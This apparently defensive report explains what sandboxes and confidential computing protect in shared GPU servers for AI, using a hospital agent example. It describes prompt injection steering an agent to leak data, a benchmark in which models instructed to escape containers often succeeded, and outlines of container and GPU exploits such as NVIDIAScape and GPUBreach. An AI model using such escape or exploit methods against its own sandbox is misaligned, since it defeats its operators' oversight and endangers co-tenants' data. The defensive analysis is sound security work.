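# Untrusted workloads and untrusted hosts: what sandboxes and confidential computing protect in AI infrastructure

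## The parties on a shared AI server and what each can attack

Large AI models run on servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), and many organisations rent these servers from a cloud operator instead of buying them. The parties sharing a rented server have no particular reason to trust one another. A customer's code may attack the machine, and whoever controls the machine may read or alter what the customer runs on it. A sandbox addresses the first danger by limiting what the code inside it can reach or change outside. Confidential computing addresses the second by using hardware to keep the machine's own operators away from data while the processor works on it. Neither can replace the other, because a sandbox relies on the operator not to abuse its control of the machine, and confidential computing relies on the customer not to run malicious code.

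In this report, a workload is the code and data that someone runs on a server, such as a model that answers questions or a program an AI agent wrote. The host is the machine that runs the workload, along with its control software and the people who administer it.

### A hospital, a rented server and a licensed model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to search its patient records. It rents a GPU server from a cloud operator and installs a model that another company has trained and licenses for a fee. The hospital sets the model up as an agent, which plans a task and carries it out step by step using software tools, with little or no human help. A doctor asks which patients' kidney function fell after a change of medication. The agent writes short programs and runs them on the records without anyone reading them first, using each result to write the next program.

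The cloud operator owns the machine and employs its administrators. The model owner wants to earn licence fees and keep copies of the model from leaking. The hospital owns the data and is accountable for it to patients and regulators. Other tenants (the operator's other customers) may have workloads on the same machine. The chip maker designed the processors and put secret keys into them. The agent's code also has to count as a party, because no one vouches for it. The agent may have made a mistake, or someone may have steered it with instructions hidden in a document.

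These parties stand to lose different things. The model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The hospital needs to protect its records, its prompts (the questions and documents it sends to the model) and the outputs, which can reveal a diagnosis as plainly as the record does and can harm a patient if someone alters them. The agent holds credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to log in to the hospital's databases. The risk from a stolen key grows with the privileges attached to it, according to *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission on agent security to the US standards agency NIST by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The operator needs to protect the machine itself. All of them need availability, meaning that the service keeps running.

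*Confidential Computing for AI*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes much the same situation as a three-way "Trust Dilemma". The model owner fears that the operator's administrators will extract the weights. The data owner fears the operator too, and fears that the model provider will misuse or leak data. The infrastructure provider cannot assume that tenants' workloads are free of malicious code. This is a fair account of who distrusts whom, but it omits the chip maker, which all the other parties have to trust.

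### Why each layer can read the ones above it

A server is a stack of layers, with the processor and memory chips at the bottom. Firmware, which is built-in software, starts the machine, and part of the firmware keeps running afterwards for jobs such as controlling the fans. The hypervisor, the next layer up, divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Every virtual machine has an operating system with a kernel at its core, and programs use system calls to request files, memory and network access from the kernel. The programs, including the model server and the agent's scripts, are the top layer.

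Lower layers of this stack are more privileged than the layers above them. *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas's analysis of one of Intel's designs for protecting programs from the host, explains that on ordinary machines, software at one privilege level can freely read and modify the code and data of all less privileged levels. A program therefore trusts everything beneath it, whether or not its author considered this.

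The way a computer hands out memory shows why. Programs use virtual addresses instead of the real addresses of the memory chips, and the processor translates them using page tables that the kernel maintains. If the agent's script tries an address that the kernel has not mapped, the processor stops the access and passes control to the kernel. The script therefore cannot address another program's memory, but the kernel can, because it writes the tables and can point an entry to any address. The processor then uses a second set of tables, controlled by the hypervisor, to translate the addresses that the kernel treats as real. So the kernel can reach only its own virtual machine's share of memory, while the hypervisor can reach all the shares.

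Some layer has to divide up the memory, and the layer that does so can read it. Two consequences follow for the hospital.

The first concerns attacks by code on the host. The agent's script starts with few privileges, but even to open a file it must make a request to the kernel, which has many more. If the kernel mishandles a request, the script may gain the kernel's privileges, so hosts need special protection from code. gVisor's *Security Model*, which explains the design of a widely used sandbox, gives the example of a bug known as Dirty Cow. A program opened a particular file or made a particular system call, used several threads to create a race condition inside the kernel, and gained control over a page of memory that belonged to the system. An attacker can often use that control to take over the rest of the system.

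Attacks by the host on code are much easier because they need no bug. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can use ordinary privileges to copy the weights out of memory, read the patient records and take the database password. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, because the model has to work on decrypted data. On a conventional cloud server, the hospital has a contract with the operator and perhaps an audit, but no technical protection.

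### Threat models and trusted computing bases

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, what needs protection and what is left out. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write internet standards, describes it as a way to identify the threats that matter and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Designers need to exclude some threats because almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough time and money.

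The usual threat model of the internet assumes that an attacker controls the connection between two computers but has not compromised the computers themselves. Encrypted connections rely on that assumption. When the hospital sends records to a rented server, though, somebody else controls that server, and the connection's encryption no longer protects the records once they arrive.

The trusted computing base is every component that must work correctly for a protection to hold. NIST's glossary entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes any hardware, firmware or software that helps enforce the security policy. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the user depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the base for an ordinary cloud virtual machine includes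 the hardware, the operator's operating system and hypervisor, and all the customer's own software. A flaw in any privileged part of the base can compromise the security of the whole system.

NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing system resources it isn't authorised to use. Sandboxes range from a filter on system calls to a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. In every case the attacker in the threat model is the code inside, and the trusted computing base includes the host, so a sandbox does not stop the host's operator from reading what is inside it. gVisor's developers, for example, say they rely on the host's operating system and hardware to defend against hardware-based attacks, and on the host's resource limits to stop a program from exhausting the machine's resources.

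Confidential computing protects the workload from the host. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area in which outsiders cannot view or alter the data, or alter the code. Processors commonly achieve this by encrypting the workload's memory and blocking the hypervisor's access to it. "Attested" means that the hardware also produces a signed statement of which software it has started, so the hospital can check this remotely. Because the host is now the attacker, the design removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the administrators from the trusted computing base, leaving the chip, its firmware and everything inside the TEE. If the agent's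 code runs inside the TEE, the hardware protects that code too. According to the Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the technology addresses threats external to the workload but not weaknesses inside the boundary.

### How the host joined the list of attackers

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, covers the ordinary case and shows how large a change this is. The kernel protects users from one another and protects its own state from users without special privileges. The model assumes that the hardware behaves according to its specification. Nothing the root user (the administrator account with full privileges) does counts as a security breach, and attacks that require physical access are out of scope unless the system has defences configured for them.

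Kernel developers needed a second document for confidential computing. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, begin with the older list of attackers: programs running on the machine, people on a network, people who can plug something into an exposed port such as USB, and people who can modify a disk while the machine is off. To these they add "a potentially misbehaving host". They do not assume that the operator is malicious. The host's software is large and offers many openings, and there is value in not having to depend on it. Still, a host that does misbehave is a stronger opponent than a hacker on the network, because it sits on the same physical machine and controls most of the guest's communication with hardware. (The guest is the virtual machine, seen from the host.)

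Reshetova and Bilbao sort the threats from such a host into four kinds. The host can change the guest's firmware, kernel or start-up settings before the guest runs. It can read or tamper with data moving between the guest and its disks or network cards. It can send the guest's kernel malformed input to exploit flaws in how the kernel handles it. Finally, it can send well-formed but harmful input, such as a false time of day or predictable values for the guest's random number generator.

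The two documents differ most on the third of these, malformed input. Under the general threat model, a device that reports values outside its documented range exposes only a regular bug, unless the driver's documentation promises protection against hostile input. In a confidential virtual machine, the host provides most of the devices, so the same values may be the start of an attack. Code that was adequate for decades now has to withstand hostile input it wasn't written to handle.

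The host still allots processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and it can withdraw them at any time. The cloud operator can therefore always shut down the hospital's workload, so Reshetova and Bilbao place denial of service by the host outside their threat model.

### What each protection is designed to stop

The table below shows which attackers in the hospital example each of the two protections is designed to stop. A "yes" refers only to the design aim. The table does not show how well the protections achieve it.

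| Attacker | Sandbox | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | Yes, for the machine and everything outside the sandbox; no, for records and credentials placed inside it | No |
| An outsider who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads | No, though it limits what the misled agent's code can reach | No |
| Another tenant on the same machine | Yes, where the operator confines that tenant's code | Yes, as a further barrier; only partly against indirect leaks |
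| The operator's administrators, or an intruder who controls the host's software | No | Yes, against reading and altering; no, against switching the service off |
| Someone with physical access to the server | No | Partly, and threat models differ |
| The model owner, through software that leaks records | Partly, by cutting off network access and files | No, if that software runs inside the protected area |
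| The hospital's own staff, if they try to copy the weights | No | Only if the virtual machine also shuts out those who rent it |
| The chip maker or its suppliers | No | No |

ANSSI calls protection against an untrusted hypervisor the core value of confidential computing, but concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It expects ordinary virtual machines to give adequate protection against other tenants and recommends confidential ones as an additional layer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) likewise credits confidential computing with only partial protection against other tenants, who may still learn something from side channels such as timing and memory access patterns.

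An outsider can get past the protections in both columns by hiding an instruction in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. The attack works because the agent's job is to read documents, and it can mistake the planted instruction for a real one. The hardware still protects the agent's execution, even when the agent is carrying out the wrong task. Forough and colleagues point out that a TEE can keep the agent's working data confidential from the operator while the agent, following the planted instruction, sends the same data out through its own outputs or tool calls.

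The hospital's staff administer the kernel beneath the model server, so by default they can read the weights. To the model owner, the hospital is therefore another untrusted host. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes three levels of adoption. In the strictest, the virtual machine has no interactive logins and runs only the approved workload and a few supporting utilities, which also reduces exposure to an organisation's own administrators.

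The sources disagree about whether confidential computing should protect against physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium counted simple ones as in scope, such as reading data out of chilled memory chips, listening in on the connections between components and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excluded only long, invasive attacks, such as those that need an electron microscope. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The vendors' position matters more to the hospital, which will be using a vendor's chip. The people with the easiest physical access to a rented server work for the operator, the party that confidential computing was supposed to remove from the trusted computing base. If the hospital seriously expects its operator to tamper with the hardware, ANSSI's advice is to use a different operator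 or a physically secured machine of its own. Even with its own machine, the hospital would have to trust the processor's maker.

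## How sandboxes separate untrusted code from the host

If the hospital trusts its cloud operator and worries only about the programs its agent writes, it can confine those programs in several ways. These differ mainly in how much of the host's own software a confined program can reach. We can compare four designs by following the same request through each. A script written by the agent makes a system call to open a file of laboratory results.

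### One file, four designs

The simplest sandbox is a process (a running program) with restrictions on it. When a script in this sandbox tries to open a file for reading, its request, a system call, goes straight to the host's kernel, where a filter called seccomp-bpf checks whether the process may make that kind of call. If it may, the kernel finds the file, checks that the script's user account has permission to read it, and returns a number that the script uses to read the file. An administrator can also apply chroot, which makes one directory look to the process like the entire disk.

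Allowing only a short list of system calls exposes less of the kernel to attack, but it also breaks programs that need other calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineers about their microVM software, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. It is hard to choose a short list for an agent that writes a new program for every question. Filtering is still worth doing because kernel bugs are concentrated in code that programs seldom use. One study cited in the paper found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

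A container adds a private view of the machine. Namespaces, a kernel feature, give the container its own process numbers, user IDs and network interfaces, and control groups limit its share of processor time and memory. A container runtime such as runc sets this up when the container starts. When the script opens its file, the host's kernel still does the work, but it looks up the name among the container's files. Docker, the best-known container software, normally works this way. Every container on the machine uses the same kernel, so a script that takes over the kernel controls them all.

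gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the script and the real one. A component called the platform intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry, which gVisor's developers wrote from scratch in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. The Sentry provides Linux's system calls, memory management and network stack, yet to the host it is just another program. It answers requests about files internal to the sandbox itself. The laboratory results are on the host's disk, though, and the Sentry cannot open host files. It sends the request to a separate host process, the Gofer, as gVisor's documentation describes. The Sentry makes some host system calls for its own purposes, but it never forwards the script's call, so the script does not control what reaches the host's kernel.

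A microVM has its own real Linux kernel. In Firecracker, the script's call goes to this guest kernel, which looks up the file in its own filesystem. If the contents are not already in memory, the guest kernel requests certain numbered blocks from its virtual disk. The Firecracker process on the host receives this request, which doesn't include the file's name, and reads the blocks from a disk image through the host's kernel. Agache and colleagues chose a virtual disk over a shared host directory because filesystem code is large and complex, and a virtual disk keeps the guest from interacting with much of the host's filesystem code.

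KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the guest and control its memory. The jailer is a wrapper that confines the Firecracker process itself to 24 system calls and 30 kinds of device request. This applies the first design to a program whose developers know exactly what it needs.

| Design | Host software the script can attack | What has to fail before the script controls the host |
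|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel code behind every permitted call | One flaw in that code, or one permission set too generously |
| Container | The same, and sometimes the runtime | One flaw in the kernel or the runtime, or one careless setting |
| gVisor | The platform, the Sentry and the Gofer | Usually the Sentry first, then the restrictions around it or the host's kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | KVM and Firecracker's few virtual devices | KVM alone, or Firecracker first and then the jailer or the host's kernel |

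The guest kernel does not appear in the last row because the design already treats it as hostile. An agent can take over its own guest kernel and still be inside the sandbox. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy treats the Sentry similarly. A Sentry exploit is a notable bug, but it is not an escape unless it gets through both layers. The extra layer has been useful in practice. Google Cloud told customers in *gVisor* that a Linux kernel vulnerability did not affect workloads inside its gVisor-based sandbox, though they still had to upgrade to protect the system containers on each machine.

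### The cost of another kernel

Virtual machines used to be too slow and too large to start for every small job. They typically took seconds to boot, and QEMU, the usual software for running them on Linux, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices. Agache and colleagues kept KVM, which has about 120,000 lines, and replaced QEMU with roughly 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. Their replacement provided a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had no GPU support, so this microVM was suitable for running an agent's scripts but not its model.

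Firecracker started application code in under 125 milliseconds, added less than 5 MB of memory per microVM, and could create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. Low memory overhead matters when one host runs many microVMs. AWS's Lambda service runs customers' functions in as little as 128 MB each, so about 8,000 of them fit in a terabyte, and an overhead of 5 MB each adds about 40 GB, or 4%. Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda when demand was high, so AWS kept a small pool of microVMs already booted.

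The hospital could start a fresh microVM for each script, because an eighth of a second is short compared with the time a model takes to write the script. Lambda starts fewer microVMs by reusing each one for successive runs of the same function, for up to 12 hours. If the hospital did the same, a script could access whatever the previous one left behind.

gVisor has no guest kernel to boot, and gVisor (2019) describes its program as a drop-in component for Docker and for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. It pays on each call instead. Opening the laboratory file took one trip to the kernel in a container; in gVisor it takes an interception, work by the Sentry and a request to the Gofer. A script that does long calculations will hardly notice, but one that opens thousands of small files will.

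Line counts can also understate how much code a sandbox depends on. Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel to schedule guests, manage memory and read disks. Agache and colleagues concede that this makes its trusted computing base larger, but they claim that the guest can directly reach only a small part of that code.

### Escapes from containers

Each of these designs depends on the software that enforces it having no exploitable flaws. For containers, that assumption failed several times in 2025 and 2026.

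*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws in runc in November 2025, each of which could lead to a full breakout. Linux exposes some kernel settings as files, and runc is supposed to stop containers from writing to the dangerous ones. An attacker could make runc act on the wrong files while it set up a container, and so gain control of the host or crash it. The attacker needed some control over how the container started, so a script inside a container that someone else had configured could not carry out the attack. An agent with permission to build containers could do so through the build instructions in a Dockerfile.

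One of the three flaws let an attacker bypass AppArmor and SELinux, two common add-on defences, which made them unreliable. A user namespace, which can leave the container's administrator account with no special rights on the host, was a better barrier against the other two flaws. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and do not count escapes from them as security bugs.

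The next failure was in the shared kernel. According to University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a flaw called Copy Fail, introduced in 2017, let an unprivileged user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file the user could read. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that attackers could use it to gain root privileges across cloud and Kubernetes workloads, and that a working exploit was already circulating. Containers offer little protection against this kind of flaw because they share one kernel and its in-memory file copies. Researchers found Copy Fail with help from AI analysis. Similar flaws followed within weeks. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists Dirty Frag and Dirty Decrypt, both with public exploit code.

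Linux developers fixed CVE-2022-0492, a container escape through the control-group feature, in 2022. But the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* reports that attackers are exploiting it on systems that have not been updated.

### How often AI models get out

That old flaw is also one of 18 test cases in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave a model a command line inside a container and told it to escape. The model succeeded only if it returned a secret string stored in a file outside the container. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still confined.

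Each task contained a known weakness, which the model had to find for itself. Four tasks involved Kubernetes, eight the container runtime or its settings, and six the kernel. The easiest involved configuration mistakes, such as giving the container control of the Docker service that had started it. An experienced security professional would need less than ten minutes for one of these and up to two hours for the hardest. Every model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

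GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper later gives 56% for Opus. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The two leading models had high success rates on the two easiest levels, 40% on the middle level, and 0% on the two hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

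These rates reflect persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2, at 27%, did much worse than its predecessor, but it also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts. Opus 4.5 never stopped early, and it failed partly because it had trouble finding the flaw. Its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when Marchand and colleagues told it which flaw was present.

The paper needed an update within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, and its overall success rate was about 84%. In all 14 failed attempts the sandbox had crashed, typically because the model's own exploit broke it. The improvement over Opus 4.5 is real, but its size is hard to measure because the newer models had budgets of 100 million tokens, forty times as much. The benchmark counts crashes as failures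 because a crash would attract attention and end the agent's session, but on a machine shared with other tenants, a crash may itself be an attack.

These figures don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a well-kept container, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape and ran no monitoring. The results do show that exploiting a known flaw or a careless setting no longer requires a human expert. Models also found four routes the researchers had not intended. In two they logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with well-known default credentials, and in the other two they used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. The researchers specialise in testing escapes and still left those openings by accident, so a hospital's IT department would probably leave at least as many.

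Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Hypervisors have flaws too. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a 16-year-old error in KVM that affects hosts allowing nested virtualisation, where a guest runs its own virtual machines. KVM then falls back on an older method that keeps memory tables in software, and the error let it reuse a page of those tables in the wrong role. According to the University of Michigan's alert *Januscape Linux flaw*, someone with root access in a guest could run code as root on the host and take over every other guest there. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026)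 notes that the published exploit crashed the host, though some reports claimed that a full exploit existed.

Zapscape, a second flaw in the same part of KVM, followed in August. It also requires nested virtualisation, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, demonstrated a way to run commands on the host as root.

Firecracker's small size does not protect against flaws of this kind, because it still uses KVM. The jailer does not help either, because it confines only the Firecracker process, while KVM runs inside the host's kernel. Switching nested virtualisation off does help, but if the hospital rents a virtual machine and wants to run each script in a microVM inside it, the operator has to leave nested virtualisation on. That exposes the operator's host to the hospital and to any other tenant with the same feature. AWS runs Lambda's microVMs directly on physical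 servers, with no outer virtual machine.

Firecracker has also had flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A guest with root privileges could crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions, perhaps run code on the host. The error was in support for PCI, a standard way of attaching devices, which the developers added as an option after the 2020 design. Users who turn it off may lose some speed. AWS said the flaw affected none of its services and credited Anthropic with reporting it. Three months earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) had disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

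There is still a case for microVMs, even though virtual machines are not completely secure. Copy Fail affected most versions of Linux and required only an ordinary user account, whereas Januscape and Zapscape required root in the guest, which agents often have, and an optional host feature, which operators can disable.

### Leaks through the processor

A sandbox can also fail when all its software is correct, because tenants on one machine share a processor. A circuit called the branch predictor uses the behavior of earlier code to predict which instructions will come next, and the processor starts running them early to save time. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but the discarded work can leave traces that another program detects by timing its own memory accesses. In Spectre-family attacks, a malicious program trains the branch predictor so that the processor, while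 running a victim's program, starts early on instructions that reveal the victim's data.

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, does this from a guest to its host. On all of AMD's Zen processors, the predictor could not tell host code from guest code, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by Solar Designer (2025) on a security mailing list. Recent Intel processors separated the two better but still had gaps. A malicious guest could therefore influence QEMU on the host and read secrets from QEMU's memory, such as disk encryption keys. Xen, a hypervisor with a different structure, was not affected.

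The attack leaked 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. At that rate, copying 100 GB of model weights would take about a century. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so most of the time goes to finding it. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that finding and leaking one takes 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Channels this slow mainly endanger keys and passwords, which may give an attacker access to much more data.

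Linux's existing Spectre defences cleared the branch predictor when the processor switched between processes. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page explains that QEMU can start running after its guest pauses without such a switch. The fix also clears the predictor at that point, and kernels built with it apply it by default.

Stronger software isolation does little to stop leaks through hardware side channels. gVisor's developers acknowledge that these channels may be open to any code on a machine, whether native, sandboxed or virtualised. Agache and colleagues argue that no single layer can stop all such attacks. AWS disables simultaneous multithreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core, on its Firecracker machines and avoids sharing files between guests. Firecracker itself does not prevent leaks through power use or temperature. A customer that rents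 a whole machine has no other tenants who could spy on it, but loses the savings from sharing.

### The host's view of the sandbox

All the sandboxes described here depend on an honest host. In the first two designs, the host's kernel opens the laboratory file. Under gVisor, the Sentry holds the script's data in the memory of an ordinary host program. A microVM never passes the file's name to the host, but the host reads the microVM's disk image and holds its memory in a host process.

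Agache and colleagues count this openness as a benefit. An administrator who lists the programs running on a Firecracker host sees every microVM and can stop one with the same command as any other program. AWS does not routinely give its operators access to the machines in service, but this is a company policy, and the hospital cannot check from inside a microVM that AWS follows it.

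## Sharing GPUs between workloads that do not trust each other

The agent's scripts have so far run on CPUs, but the hospital's model needs a GPU, and so would a script that trains a small prediction model on the laboratory results. A sandbox protects the host less well when the code inside it can use a GPU, and the risk to the hospital also depends on who else is using that GPU.

### How a GPU weakens a sandbox

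A program controls a GPU through a driver, a large piece of software that runs partly in the kernel. Programs send most commands to the driver through ioctl, a general-purpose system call for devices. gVisor's Sentry normally doesn't forward a program's system calls, but it can't handle these itself without imitating NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the Sentry instead copies the command's parameters and issues the command to the real driver in the host's kernel. gVisor permits only a limited list of commands, which its developers compiled by running many GPU programs. If the driver mishandles a command on that list, gVisor does not protect the host.

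The filter around the Sentry is also weaker than usual. It cannot inspect parameters held in memory, and one of the calls it must allow gives access to a further set of commands. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for this feature, notes that NVIDIA publishes driver vulnerabilities in batches every three to four months, with too little detail to tell how many of them a filter could stop.

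GPUs also read and write the server's main memory without involving the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The processor's page tables that confine the script do not restrict DMA. A separate unit, the IOMMU, can limit which addresses a device reaches if the operator has enabled it. gVisor does not check the memory buffers that a program passes to the GPU.

Finally, software has to add the driver's files and the GPU device to a container before the container starts. For NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this, and parts of it run on the host with full privileges.

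NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, keeps its whole security policy in force when an operator adds a GPU. That may well be true, but adding the GPU lets sandboxed code reach more host code under the same policy. gVisor still protects against ordinary Linux flaws when a workload uses a GPU, which is a good reason to keep using it.

### Ways to share a GPU

| Method | What it separates | What tenants still share |
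|---|---|---|
| Taking turns (time-slicing) | Each program's GPU addresses | The driver, caches and memory chips |
| Running side by side (Multi-Process Service) | Each program's GPU addresses | The driver, caches and memory chips, and the effects of one another's errors |
| Hardware partitions (Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | Caches, memory controllers and the paths to memory | Some memory-management hardware, and the driver if the partitions go to containers |
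| A whole GPU for one virtual machine (passthrough) | The device and its driver | Sometimes the links between GPUs |

In the first two methods, the only barrier between tenants' data is the page tables that the driver maintains in GPU memory. Partitions add a physical barrier. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each partition has its own ports on the chip's internal network, cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips.

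Passthrough gives a virtual machine the entire GPU, and the driver runs in the guest's kernel. A tenant who exploits a driver flaw takes over a kernel they already controlled. However, a customer who needs a tenth of a GPU pays for all of it. NVIDIA also offers virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share a GPU, each with its own copy of the driver.

### A container escape in three lines

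The NVIDIA Container Toolkit prepares a container by running small programs called hooks on the host. In 2025 the security company Wiz found that one of these hooks took its environment variables from the container's image. The image is the package of files and settings from which a container starts, and customers supply it on many AI services. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load an extra library as it starts. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the hook also used the container's own files as its working directory. An attacker could therefore put a malicious library in the image and name it in LD_PRELOAD, and the hook would run it on the host with full (root) privileges.

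Wiz did this with a three-line Dockerfile and a library that wrote a file on the host as proof. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable in only one mode. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 in July 2025, two months after Wiz reported it. Operators who could not upgrade could disable the hook.

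An attacker on such a machine could steal the other customers' weights and data and corrupt their outputs. Hardware partitions on the GPU would not have helped, because the hook runs on the CPU before any GPU code starts. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine, with a GPU passed through to it, would have confined the attacker to its own virtual machine. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind.

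The toolkit has had other flaws like this. Wiz had disclosed a similar escape the year before, and another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, followed in July 2026. It is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a severity score of 8.5. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 contains the fix.

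### Data left behind for the next user

GPU cores have a small, fast scratch area called local memory. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that many GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear it between programs. The company did not list NVIDIA as affected. An attacker could run a GPU program that copied out whatever the last program had left in local memory. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying this took fewer than ten lines of code.

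Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) tested the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a seven-billion-parameter language model. The attack leaked about 5.5 MB per GPU call, or about 181 MB per question. That was enough for a listener to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision, though not perfectly. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports that the listener sometimes recovered "Facebook" where the model had written another company's name.

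This attack exposes the model's answers, which in the hospital's case could include diagnoses. The attacker had to be on the same machine, reading GPU memory while the model answered, so giving each tenant a whole GPU would have prevented it, provided the operator cleared the device between customers. Taking turns doesn't protect tenants if nobody clears the memory between turns. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's fix, an operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. Without such a fix, programmers would have to add clearing instructions to every GPU program that uses local memory, then check that the compiler had not removed them as useless.

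### Bit flips in a neighboring model

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. An attacker can use it to change data they have no permission to write.

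Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They spent 30 hours on each of four memory banks and found eight bits that would flip. The attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, in slices of about 250 milliseconds. To place the victim's data on one of these bits, the attacker claimed a large block of memory and then released the piece containing the bit. The victim's software reused that piece for its model weights.

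A single bit flip did great damage because of how the weights are stored. A 16-bit weight has a sign, five exponent bits *E* and a fraction *m*, and its value is usually ±(1 + *m*) × 2^(*E* − 15). Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything the network computes from it. In five image-recognition models, flipping this bit once cut average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the fraction made almost no difference. The attack needed only about eight attempts on average to find a weight that ruined a model.

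This attack corrupts the victim's outputs but does not expose the weights or data. Lin and colleagues point out that hardware partitions or a whole GPU for each virtual machine would prevent it, because the attack needs both tenants' data in the same memory bank. Operators could also turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as NVIDIA recommended, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

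*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, showed that an attacker could steal data as well as corrupt it. With ECC off, the attacker flips a bit in one of its own GPU page table entries so that the entry points to another of its page tables. It can then rewrite that table and reach any address in GPU memory. The researchers used this access to copy weights out of a running language model server and to recover the secret key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a cryptographic program. NVIDIA's software wipes memory when a program releases it, but here the wiping helped the attacker, who had filled the memory with a pattern and could tell from the zeros which memory the victim had used.

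GPUBreach also gave the attacker root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU limited the GPU to a few of the driver's buffers, but the driver used their contents without checking them. One buffer held messages of up to 16 parts. The attacker set one message's part count to 17, and the driver copied data past the end of its own memory. Two other attacks from 2026 reached the host only with the IOMMU disabled, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default setting.

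### When error correction fails

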